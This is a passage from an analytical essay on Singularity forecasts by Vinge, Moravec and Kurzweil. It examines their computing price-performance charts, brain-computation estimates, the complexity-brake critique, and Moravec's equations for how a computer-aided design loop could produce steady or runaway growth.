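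Vinge also suggested a possible sign of a coming Singularity. If programmers of very powerful systems began replacing conventional software engineering with less predictable methods modelled on biology, the complexity barrier was probably being overcome. He thought that within ten or fifteen years, animals might be the best comparison for the most powerful systems.

In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) argued that the software problem could also limit hardware. If people couldn't manage complexity above a certain limit, research in physics and materials science would eventually flounder, and hardware improvement would level off too. Simple, regular parts such as memory chips would probably keep improving for longer.

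Two years later, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) suggested that hardware progress could slow for a different reason. Spectacular software failures would reduce demand for better hardware, since nobody could use it properly, and manufacturers would slow down even without an obvious physical barrier. He still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. Because either weak demand or inadequate design tools could slow hardware improvement, testing his 1993 explanation requires evidence of why manufacturers slowed down as well as when.

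## Why did Hans Moravec think that computing was improving faster than exponentially?

Vinge cited Moravec for the steady improvement of hardware, but by 1998 Moravec thought that the improvement was speeding up. He had collected the prices and speeds of computers built over almost a century and concluded that the doubling time of computing power per dollar had fallen from two years to one. One of his explanations was that engineers had started using computers to design computers.

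### Workstations in place of drafting boards

The explanation takes up only a few sentences of the 1998 paper. In the 1980s, Moravec wrote, powerful and inexpensive workstations replaced the drafting boards of circuit and computer designers, who automated more and more steps of their work. The time companies needed to bring a new generation of computer to market fell from two years at the beginning of the decade to less than nine months.

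Workstations are computers, so this is the most concrete example of the design loop. Moravec didn't spell out the loop in the paper, although he put a similar feedback into equations a year later. He also didn't say how much of the time saved was due to the tools. In the same passage he mentioned that microcomputers had reached the consumer market, that the industry had become more diverse and competitive, and that computing and communications had grown into the largest industries on earth. A bigger industry can shorten the time between new computers without better tools. A company that can afford three design teams can stagger their work and release a computer every eight months, even though each one takes two years to design.

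More frequent generations also matter less if each brings a smaller improvement. By Moravec's figures, performance doubled every 18 months in the 1980s, so a computer that came out two years after its predecessor would have been about 2.5 times as good. In the late 1990s, when performance doubled every 12 months, a computer that came out after nine months would have been about 1.7 times as good. New generations arrived more than two and a half times as often, but performance's growth rate rose by only half. Moravec gave no source for the two-year or nine-month intervals.

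Moravec had described a fuller feedback loop, in software, two decades earlier. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), a memo he wrote as a student at Stanford, he argued that more powerful computers would let AI researchers compare rival methods by experiment and leave more of the programming to the machine. These gains would improve the systems the researchers were using, so that clumsy early programs would be "busily contributing to their own improvement". In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he went further and expected machines with human abilities to work as programmers and engineers on their own software and hardware, with each generation more intelligent and cheaper than the last.

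That is close to Good's argument, but Moravec didn't use it in 1998 to explain why computing was accelerating. David Villa, a reader of the paper, suggested that spending somewhat more on a supercomputer might produce a machine beyond the human level, after which the process would "bootstrap". Moravec replied that it would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that nobody saw enough need for it. He didn't discuss whether the bootstrapping would work.

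### The chart of 150 computers

Moravec's evidence was a chart, on a logarithmic scale, of the MIPS that $1,000 could buy between 1900 and 1997, at 1997 prices. The points curve upwards instead of following a straight line. According to its caption, the chart covers 150 computers, but the data he published with it have 134 entries, one of which is a person calculating by hand.

According to Moravec, mechanical and electromechanical calculators became a thousand times faster than hand calculation between 1900 and 1940. The computation available at a given cost then rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, and by the 1990s it was rising a thousandfold every ten years. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so these figures imply that the doubling time fell from roughly four years to two years and then to one.

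The upward bend is hard to dispute over the whole century. It is even sharper in the data than in Moravec's summary, because the best machine of 1939 delivered only about 45 times as much calculation per dollar as a person working by hand. But most of the bend comes from the switch to electronics in the 1940s, before design tools existed. The tools could explain only the later drop in doubling time from two years to one, which is much harder to see in the data.

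Moravec's doubling times depend on which computers are compared, because computers of the same year differed greatly in value for money. In 1982 the IBM PC provided 0.06 MIPS per $1,000 and the Commodore 64, a cheap home computer, provided 0.27. The best value in the 1990 data is 3.5. The doubling time for those eight years is 17 months if measured from the IBM PC but 26 months if measured from the Commodore 64, which is longer than the two years Moravec gave for the earlier period. His figure of 12 months for the late 1990s also depends on the starting machine. The doubling time is between 16 and 17 months from the best value of 1990 to the only machine listed for 1997, which provided 119 MIPS per $1,000. It falls to 11 months only if one starts from a typical machine of 1993. The paper has no fitted lines that would settle which machines to use.

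Moravec noticed that the points were less scattered in the 1990s, and he thought that stronger competition was eliminating poor machines more quickly. This may be right, but a narrower selection of machines would also reduce the scatter. Nearly all the machines he listed after 1990 are personal computers, whereas the earlier ones range from home computers to supercomputers.

Hanson (1998) and several other readers commented on the paper in the same journal, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. One of them, Anders Sandberg, warned that a MIPS rating depends heavily on the test program and the type of processor. Moravec answered that the collections of test programs he used for recent machines usually gave ratings within a factor of two of each other. An error of that size hardly affects a trend measured over a century, but over four years with four doublings, it could change the apparent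 doubling time from 12 months to 16 or to fewer than 10.

Sandberg also tried to fit a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in a finite time, to the data. He reported that it didn't fit and that the growth seemed to be "just superexponential". He gave no details, but this result agrees with Moravec's use of the chart to claim that progress was accelerating, not that it would become infinite.

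Moravec's earlier work gives another reason for caution. In 1978 he plotted the price of a transistor since 1950 and found a "remarkably stable" decline, by a factor of ten every five years once he allowed for gains in speed and reliability, or a halving every 18 months. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that computer speed per dollar doubled every two years in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, and every 18 months only in the 1980s. These estimates measure different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. But by the 1978 measure, progress had already reached the pace of the 1980s before engineers had their workstations.

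In 1978, Moravec also gave a different explanation for periods of faster improvement. He wrote that prices fell more steeply whenever they became low enough to open a mass market, as with transistor radios in the early 1960s and pocket calculators in the 1970s. At such times, prices could fall a hundredfold in five years, halving every nine months.

### Why he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking

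Moravec wrote of the chart that "it hints that further contractions in time scale are in store". He knew that many people in the semiconductor industry expected progress to slow. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers had warned that chips were nearing their limits, because the smallest details were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them and the circuits would soon produce too much heat. Progress sped up instead. According to Moravec, the solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, and companies paid to develop them once they were urgently needed.

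Moravec thought similar warnings in 1996 would also prove mistaken. One was that a new chip factory cost almost a billion dollars. He took this as a sign of healthy competition, since smaller, cheaper factories could make the same chips, only less economically. Another was that electrons would leak out of transistors as they shrank. He expected components that exploit the wave behaviour of electrons to gradually replace ordinary transistors, and thought progress might then become even faster.

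Moravec cited better design tools to explain why the doubling time had shrunk in the past, but he expected further acceleration because of money and new physics, not design automation.

### How much computing equals a brain

To turn his chart into a forecast, Moravec needed to know how fast a computer would have to be to match a person. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and programs in his own field, robot vision, did a similar job.

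A human retina detects edges and movements at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. An efficient program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The calculation is therefore:

1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec took to be 100,000 times that of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume, the whole brain is equivalent to 100,000 times the retina's 1,000 MIPS, or 100 million MIPS. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec later compared weights instead. He divided the brain's 1,500 grams by the 0.02 grams of processing circuitry in the retina, got 75,000, and rounded the resulting 75 million MIPS up to 100 million.

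Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain's computing power for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were so evenly matched.

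This is a weak check, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain were a hundred times as powerful, his efficiency would have been 1 in 3,000, which isn't obviously less believable for an organ that did not evolve to play chess.

Sandberg objected to scaling up from the retina at all. He wrote that evolution has highly optimised the retina and that its circuits are unusually uniform. It also has to be flat to work, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing. His own estimate, based on the connections between small groups of cortical cells and the signals that pass along them, was 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

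Sandberg also thought that Moravec should have compared numbers of neurons, not volumes, and that this would show Moravec's figure to be ten or a hundred times too small. He seems to have been mistaken, because by his own count the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would make Moravec's figure too large.

Moravec agreed that the retina was atypical and said that he would have used another part of the brain if he had known of a good computer equivalent. He defended using volume by arguing that two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should favour whichever arrangement does the most computing in a given space. He admitted that the retina's need to be thin and transparent might make it do more computing per unit of volume than other tissue, or less, because that need restricts its design. He also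 thought that counting signals, as Sandberg's own estimate did, was a poor way to measure the useful result of a computation.

The reply explains his choice of volume but leaves the uncertainty about as large as Sandberg suggested. As with Vinge's dates, this has a limited effect on the forecast, because with a yearly doubling, a hundredfold error moves it by less than seven years.

### Forecasts from the 1970s to 1998

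Moravec first expected human-level machines to come from a huge government project and only later from cheap computers. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled learning from his work on computer vision in the early 1970s that the available machines were far too slow. He compared switching in the brain and in electronic circuits, and estimated that a machine would need about a trillion operations per second. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach this speed in about ten years by connecting a million microprocessors, for a few billion dollars.

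Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers needed only the right programs. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that current ideas would be enough even with a billion times the processing power, though he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase that Moravec wanted. He also proposed a test. If only speed were missing, Moravec should have been able to show a program that succeeded slowly. By Moravec's figures, the laboratory's computer should be able to process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and he had already used several times that much computer time.

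Moravec gave a partial answer in the 1978 article. He often had to process tens of images to learn whether a change had improved his robot's vision program, which took hours, and he couldn't try ideas that needed a hundred times more computing. Slow computers can therefore keep researchers from finding the right program, even if those computers could run it once it was found.

By the end of the 1970s, Moravec saw that there would be no Apollo programme for AI. He now thought that a supercomputer could be powerful enough in about 20 years, given the kind of effort that went into the weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s, that seemed unlikely too. AI researchers were still using computers of about 1 MIPS, because their budgets shrank as fast as computing became cheaper. He therefore began to ask when an affordable machine would be fast enough. The table follows his 2004 account.

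| Forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | about 1 trillion | a million linked microprocessors | in about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | not restated | a supercomputer | in about 20 years |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10 trillion | a $10,000 computer | about 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot* (1998) | 100 trillion | a $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the computing needed to match the brain rose tenfold between the two books because he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. He also lowered the price of the machine tenfold, so the new target required a hundred times as much computing per dollar. At one doubling every two years, this would have added 13 years to the forecast. He kept the date at about 2030 because his updated chart showed that the cost of computing was falling faster.

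In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), Moravec wrote that *Mind Children* and *Robot* both put humanlike performance forty years away, which moves the date from 2028 to 2038. He explained that faster growth in computing had only partly made up for the greater difficulty of reaching that performance.

Moravec's most definite hardware forecast, in the 1998 paper, was that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He said that this followed from the rate of progress at the time, but if the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled every year from its 1997 level of 119 MIPS, it would reach 100 million MIPS in about 2017. If it doubled every 18 months, it would get there in about 2026. In *Rise of the Robots* he likewise allowed 30 or 40 years for a millionfold increase, which takes only 20 years if computing power doubles annually. His forecasts therefore didn't depend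 on the doubling time shrinking further, or even on its staying at one year.

Moravec thought working robots would take longer than the hardware. He expected four generations of them, with minds comparable to a lizard's by 2010, then a mouse's, a monkey's and, by 2040, a human's. He warned in the preface that his schedule was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

All these dates assume that AI improves about as fast as researchers get better computers. Hanson asked whether it would then be better to dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec responded with a small model in which a researcher and a computer each cost $100,000 a year and the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers would have fast enough computers in year 20. If the same budget paid for only ten researchers, each would have a fast enough computer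 in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because progress depends partly on luck and therefore on the number of attempts. Hanson replied that the model also needed a formula for how the rate of successful attempts depends on computer speed and the number of researchers.

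## How did Ray Kurzweil turn the design loop into a law of accelerating returns?

Moravec thought computer-aided design was one of several reasons computing had sped up, but Kurzweil treated it as an example of a law that he believed governed all evolution, from the first cells to the microchip. He came to the subject as an inventor who thought most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. He began to track how fast components were improving so that he could design products for the year he would finish them.

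### Two feedback loops

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil starts from positive feedback in evolutionary processes, where each stage produces methods that help create the next. DNA gave living things a way to record the results of evolutionary experiments. Brains later gave rise to technology, and people use each generation of tools to make the next. Because the methods keep improving, progress gets faster, and its "returns", such as speed or cost-effectiveness, grow exponentially.

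In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) says that evolution accumulates "order", which he defines as information that fits a purpose. For an organism the purpose is survival, and for a program that picks shares it is making money. He gives no unit for order, so people can test only the part of the law about returns.

The second feedback loop is investment. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, and Kurzweil argues that this makes the exponential growth rate itself grow exponentially. Better design tools belong to the first loop, which by his account produces only ordinary exponential growth. So even if his theory is right, design tools don't explain why the growth rate rises.

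Kurzweil's wording tends to blur two meanings of "the rate of progress", the amount added in a given period and the speed of doubling. He notes that it took ninety years to reach the first MIPS per $1,000, whereas by 2001 the industry was adding another one every day. This doesn't show that doubling is getting faster, because the amount added each day also rises when the doubling time is constant.

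Kurzweil separately claims that the overall rate of technological progress doubles every ten years. He concludes that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. One gets this figure by counting all ten years of each decade at the rate reached by its end. Ten years at twice the starting rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times add up to 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000.

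The evidence for the ten-year doubling is a timeline. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. The printing press took about a century to spread, but mobile phones and the World Wide Web took only a few years. The intervals do shrink, but some measure how long a species took to evolve and others how long people took to adopt an invention. The intervals also depend on which events someone chooses to count. A historian who regarded the mobile phone as a minor improvement to the telephone would get a longer recent interval. People also know recent history in more detail and divide it more finely, which would make the intervals shrink even if progress were steady.

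### Design tools as a resource that doesn't run out

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil brings up computer design while answering an objection to exponential forecasts. Critics point out that growth stops when something runs out, as when rabbits reach Australia and multiply until they are short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded". One is the variety in its surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. The other is its own growing order, because each stage provides more powerful tools for the next. He gives the recent example of computer-assisted design tools, which allow engineers to develop the next generation of computers rapidly.

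In his talk at Edge, Kurzweil said that engineers had drawn the first computers with pencil on paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire, whereas computers now worked out twelve levels of design automatically. He said the whole process now went "much more quickly". In the 2004 version, he added that automated factories then produced the computers with little direct human intervention.

Kurzweil doesn't say how much time the tools saved, and the comparison ignores how much larger the job had become. Nobody could have drawn the 3.1 million transistors of Intel's 1993 processor by hand in the time it took to design a machine in 1950. The twelve automatic levels may have been necessary just to finish such a chip in a reasonable time. The reply about resources is also incomplete. Chip makers also need engineers, factories and paying customers, and growth will stop when any necessary input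 runs out, even if design tools never do.

### Five technologies on one chart

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century. It shows how many instructions per second $1,000 could buy, after adjusting for inflation. The machines belong to five successive technologies, which he calls paradigms:

1. electromechanical calculators, such as those used in the 1890 US census
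2. relay machines, which British codebreakers used in the Second World War
3. vacuum-tube computers, including the one with which CBS predicted Eisenhower's election
4. computers built from separate transistors, which controllers used in the first space launches
5. computers built from integrated circuits, the only stage that Moore's law describes

On a logarithmic scale the points curve upwards, as in Moravec's chart. Kurzweil used this curve to estimate doubling times of three years until 1950, two years until 1966 and one year by 2001. He doesn't say when between 1966 and 2001 the doubling time fell from two years to one. Design software spread during those years, so we can't tell from his figures whether the software and the faster growth arrived together.

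He also fitted a formula to the twentieth-century data. In a slightly simplified form, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys are:

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 bought a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second, or about one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000 the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The doubling time on this curve falls from about 3.6 years in 1910 to 2.2 years in 1950 and a little over 14 months in 2000, and would fall to eight months by 2049.

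The formula suggests that computing accelerates fairly gently. Its growth rate takes about 57 years to double, and Kurzweil remarks that the rate is "growing slowly". If the two can be compared at all, computing accelerates much more slowly than technology as a whole is supposed to, even though computing is the example he has the best data for.

The chart's weak point is the choice of machines. Kurzweil calls them "famous", but a computer can become famous for being the fastest, the cheapest or the first. In Moravec's data, two popular home machines of 1982 differed more than fourfold in value for money. The 49 machines average one every two years, so Kurzweil would have had only about eight for the period from 1950 to 1966. If computing power doubled every two years, it doubled eight times in that period. A fourfold error at one end would change that to six or ten doublings, and the doubling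 time to 2.7 or 1.6 years.

The evidence for an upward bend over the whole century is stronger. Doubling every three years for a century gives about a ten-billionfold increase, but Kurzweil's curve rises more than 100 trillionfold, a gap too large for any plausible choice of machines to close.

Kurzweil also uses the chart to answer Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, who considered Moore's law just a set of industry expectations and goals. Since computing was improving exponentially long before Moore wrote his article, Kurzweil argues that there must be a deeper cause. This is a good reply for the years before 1965, when nobody could have been keeping to Moore's timetable. After 1965, both explanations fit.

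### What happens when a technology reaches its limits

Kurzweil agrees with critics that no technology improves exponentially forever. Each one follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off near its limit. He expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide.

But he thinks a new technology takes over each time, so long-run growth is a "cascade of S-curves". As the old technology matures, companies invest in possible successors, and by the time it stalls, one of them is usually already in use in a small market. Around 1960 engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes without losing the vacuum, but manufacturers were already using transistors in portable radios. Kurzweil predicted that the sixth technology would be three-dimensional circuits, possibly made from carbon nanotubes.

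Kurzweil accepts that the cascade has a limit, because a given amount of matter and energy can support only so much computation. In 2001 he expected this to become an issue within a couple of centuries. He and the critics who say that every exponential becomes an S-curve therefore disagree about how far away the limit is.

However, a series of S-curves doesn't always produce exponential growth. Suppose that each technology improves computing a thousandfold before it levels off. If each takes 20 years, computing doubles every two years. If they take 20 years, then 30, then 45, growth slows down even though a successor arrives every time. Exponential growth requires successors to arrive at regular intervals and to offer as much improvement as the technologies they replace. Kurzweil's chart shows four transitions from one technology to the next, which is some evidence for a law but not enough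 to establish one.

### What $1,000 would buy

To turn the curve into milestones, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its connections:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

This is 200 times Moravec's figure, if one instruction counts as one calculation. Kurzweil multiplied his estimate for the brain by ten billion people to get 2 × 10^26 for the human race. He considered the brain estimate conservatively high and thought that even large errors in it would move his dates by relatively few years.

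The 2001 essay contains two sets of dates, one in a list and one in the text. The list agrees with the fitted formula, in which $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain late in 2023 and of all human brains in 2049. Both dates depend on the cheaper, brain-like type of calculation that Kurzweil assumed from 2000 onwards.

Later versions use somewhat different numbers. The trade newspaper Computerwoche printed a list of Kurzweil's predictions that begins with a $1,000 computer in 2020. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* takes a figure for the early 2030s from the 2005 book.

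| Where it appears | Date | What Kurzweil expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 essay, list | around 2023 | $1,000 buys one human brain (2 × 10^16 calculations per second) |
| 2001 essay, list | around 2037 | one cent buys one human brain |
| 2001 essay, list | around 2049 | $1,000 buys the whole human race (2 × 10^26 calculations per second) |
| 2001 essay, list | around 2059 | one cent buys the whole human race |
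| 2001 essay, text | by 2010 | supercomputers match one human brain |
| 2001 essay, text | around 2020 | personal computers match one human brain |
| 2001 essay, text | by 2030 | $1,000 matches around a thousand human brains |
| 2001 essay, text | by 2050 | $1,000 matches all human brains on Earth |
| Computerwoche | 2020 | $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second |
| Computerwoche | 2030 | $1,000 buys 1,000 times the power of a human brain |
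| 2005 book, from AI Impacts | early 2030s | $1,000 buys about 10^17 calculations per second |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. If a brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, a thousand brains perform 10^19, which is a hundred times the book's figure. In *Kurzweil's Law*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Kurzweil (2005) also gave the higher figure for 2030.

Kurzweil dated the Singularity to 2045. AI Impacts reconstructs his argument from the price of computing and global spending on it, which was more than $100 billion a year in 2005. If $1,000 bought 10^17 calculations per second, that spending would add 10^25 calculations per second of capacity each year. This equals the capacity of a billion brains at 10^16 calculations per second each, and both spending and capacity per dollar would still be rising.

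In 2001 Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence and thought that the most compelling way to get the software was to copy the design of the brain. His argument is then very similar to Good's. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, who would do a millennium of work in a year. They would first make themselves still more intelligent. Once they thought a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour.

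These figures are based only on the speed of thought. They exclude any delays from experiments or factories and any benefit from greater intelligence. Kurzweil nevertheless expects a more gradual change than Good did. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of his talk, other believers in the Singularity consider him rather conservative because he predicts a "soft takeoff". He also expects people to merge with the machines rather than be left behind.

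### The 2024 chart

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) still gave the price-performance of computing as an example of "double" exponential growth. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) presented a new chart and described it differently. The chart shows how many computations per second one dollar buys, in 2023 prices, for programmable computers from 1939 to 2023. It plots the best price-performance achieved rather than a selection of famous machines, which is a clearer rule. Kurzweil says the trend goes back to at least the 1880s, but he leaves out the older machines, and with them the slow early decades that caused much of the bend in his 2001 curve.

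Kurzweil describes the result as exponential growth that forms "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. In an interview with Science Friday, he called it a straight line. A straight line on that scale would mean a constant doubling time, not double-exponential growth. He doesn't mention a second exponential when he introduces the chart, although he still writes that progress has "continued to accelerate".

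The growth rate has changed too. In 2001 Kurzweil said that price-performance was doubling every year, and by his formula the doubling time would fall from about 14 months in 2005 to 11 months in 2023. In 2024 he put the doubling time at about 16 months. He also reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which works out to the same doubling time over 18 years.

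He also says that a dollar bought about 1.6 trillion times as much computing in 2023 as in 1959. In the interview he gave 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar for 1939 and 135 billion for the latest machine. Together, these figures imply the following doubling times.

| Period | Increase per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–1959 | about 12,000 times | about 18 months |
| 1959–2005 | about 140 million times | about 20 months |
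| 2005–2023 | about 11,200 times | about 16 months |

The first row is the least certain. In the interview, Kurzweil also described the total increase as 75 quadrillionfold, about four times what his two figures give, and that total would shorten the first doubling time to 15 or 16 months. Either way, the table shows slightly faster growth after 2005, but the change is much smaller than the earlier fall in doubling time from three years to two and then to one.

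Kurzweil still uses the design loop as part of his explanation. He now writes that the cost of computing and other information technologies falls exponentially because each improvement helps engineers design the next one. Here the loop explains only steady exponential growth, as the first feedback loop did in 2001.

Kurzweil still expects that by 2029 a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, which requires it to converse in text indistinguishably from a person. He has kept that date since his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and he still expects the Singularity in 2045. Slower growth in price-performance would normally delay forecasts based on hardware, but he defends 2029 partly by pointing to recent achievements in AI, such as language models that write essays and pass bar exams.

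In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable. In 2024 he wrote that the sharply steepening part had begun in the early 2020s. But an exponential curve has no knee. On a chart with a linear scale, it seems to bend upwards shortly before the right-hand edge, and extending the chart by twenty years moves the bend to a later date. The writer Kevin Kelly criticised Kurzweil's use of exponential growth in an essay titled *The Singularity Is Always Near*.

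Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, replied that by "singularity" he meant something like the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is difficult to see, and not a point of infinity. This answers the objection about infinity, but the curve's shape, including its apparent bend, still cannot supply the date. Kurzweil uses a fixed standard, the computing power of human brains, so the forecast for 2045 depends on whether that is the right standard.

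### The complexity brake

In *MIT Technology Review* in 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves objected that running existing software on faster computers would not be enough to produce greater intelligence. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three possible sources of the missing software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that scientists had barely begun to understand the brain and would have to speed up their research massively to finish by 2045.

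Allen and Greaves expected a "complexity brake" instead. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure was getting harder as scientists learned more, because closer study kept revealing more variation. They were describing falling returns to research, whereas Kurzweil's first feedback loop requires each stage to make the next one easier.

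In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had adapted the title of the 2005 book but cited only the 2001 essay, without answering the book's arguments. Kurzweil had already discussed the difficulty of understanding the brain in a 2001 talk, where he said that the brain was very complex but not infinitely so, and that knowledge of it was growing exponentially. He said researchers already had detailed mathematical models of several dozen regions, and he considered it conservative to expect a complete map and working models of every region within 30 years. In the 2005 book, he quoted the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter's suggestion that human brains might be too weak to understand themselves. He replied that scientists had already modelled substantial regions and that the models were rapidly becoming more complex.

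Working models are good evidence against Hofstadter's suggestion but weaker evidence against the complexity brake, because a field can progress steadily even if each new brain region takes more effort than the last. Better scanners don't settle whether the brake holds, since they supply more of the detail that Allen and Greaves thought made the brain harder to understand.

AI researchers have since made progress without first understanding the brain. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil describes a "complexity ceiling" in older AI systems, whose programmers wrote rules by hand. A set of *n* rules has 2^*n* − 1 possible combinations, so ten rules can interact in 1,023 ways. A rule that corrects one mistake may cause several others. Neural networks instead learn from examples and can solve problems that their designers don't understand.

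This weakens the complexity brake as an objection, because it makes building AI from scratch more plausible than Allen and Greaves suggested. It also means progress has relied less on copying the brain than Kurzweil expected in 2001. But the networks needed cheap computing. Kurzweil calculates that the price-performance of computing rose about 2.8 billionfold between 1969 and 2016, and he credits this increase with making large networks practical.

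## When does the design loop give steady, accelerating or unlimited growth?

Kurzweil thought that each advance makes the next one easier, while Allen and Greaves thought that it makes the next one harder. In the design loop, engineers who know more build faster computers, and faster computers help engineers learn more. Equations can't settle who was right, but they show that growth can slow down, stay exponential, or become infinite at a definite date, depending on how strong these two effects are.

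In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) wrote both links as equations, using W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed and memory of its computers. He chose units that make all the constants disappear, so a unit of time in the equations isn't a year.

### Research by people, by computers and by both

Moravec first assumed that every extra unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor:

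V = exp(W)

Here exp(W) means e^W, where e is about 2.718. He was thinking of independent inventions, such as a sorting method that needs half as much computation, a processor design that gets twice the computation from the same number of logic gates, and a type of circuit that fits twice as many gates into the same space. Together they make a computer eight times as powerful.

Suppose that a constant number of people do all the research without computers. Knowledge then grows at a steady rate, which Moravec set to 1:

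dW/dt = 1, so W = t and V = exp(t)

This is ordinary exponential growth, and computers contribute nothing to it.

Now suppose that computers do all the research and that knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

dW/dt = V = exp(W)

Dividing by exp(W) gives exp(−W) dW = dt. Integrating both sides gives −exp(−W) = t, if one starts the clock so that the constant of integration is zero. Since V is exp(W), the result is:

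V = −1/t

Time runs from negative values up to zero. V is 1/8 at t = −8, 1/4 at t = −4 and 1/2 at t = −2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. At t = 0, V is infinite.

Moravec considered a third case the most realistic. People keep working at a steady pace, but computers add more and more:

dW/dt = 1 + V

Dividing by 1 + exp(W) and integrating gives exp(W)/(1 + exp(W)) = exp(t), again with the constant set to zero. Solving for V gives:

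V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1)

The table compares the three solutions.

| Time t | People only | Computers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.1 | 0.000045 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.2 | 0.0068 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.58 |
| −0.1 | 0.90 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

The computers-only column starts higher because computers without human help must already be fairly fast to reach infinity by the same date. The last column closely follows the people-only column for a long time, then follows the computers-only column near the end.

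The intermediate step in the third case shows how late the switch comes. The left side, exp(W)/(1 + exp(W)), is V/(1 + V), the share of the research that computers do. This share equals exp(t), so it grows exponentially and reaches 100 per cent at t = 0. If people alone would double computer speed every 18 months, the share also doubles every 18 months. It does not reach half until 18 months before computer speed becomes infinite. Five years before that point, computers do a tenth of the research, and their speed grows only 11 per cent faster than it would with people alone.

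If this model were right, decades of steady improvement would not be evidence for or against a runaway, because the model predicts almost the same record as we would see if computers never did any research.

### How strong the link has to be

Moravec thought that V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching through a growing store of knowledge may take more and more computation. He therefore tried weaker links. Speed still became infinite with V = exp(√W), and even with the fourth root of W in place of the square root. It fell back to an exponential only when he made speed simply proportional to knowledge:

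V = W, so dW/dt = 1 + W and W = exp(t) − 1

For large t, this is practically the same curve as in the people-only case. A straight line on a logarithmic chart could therefore mean either that each discovery multiplies speed and people do all the research, or that each discovery only adds to speed but computers do nearly all the research.

Moravec also tried V = W². He supposed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, so the world's total computing power grows as the square of knowledge. The equation dW/dt = 1 + W² has the solution W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57. This surprised him, because he had expected everything between V = W and V = W² to be tame. He found the range in between hard to solve and joked that growth just before the singularity appears must be "non-computably rapid".

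The range is easier to solve without the constant human contribution. Let knowledge grow as some power p of itself:

dW/dt = W^p

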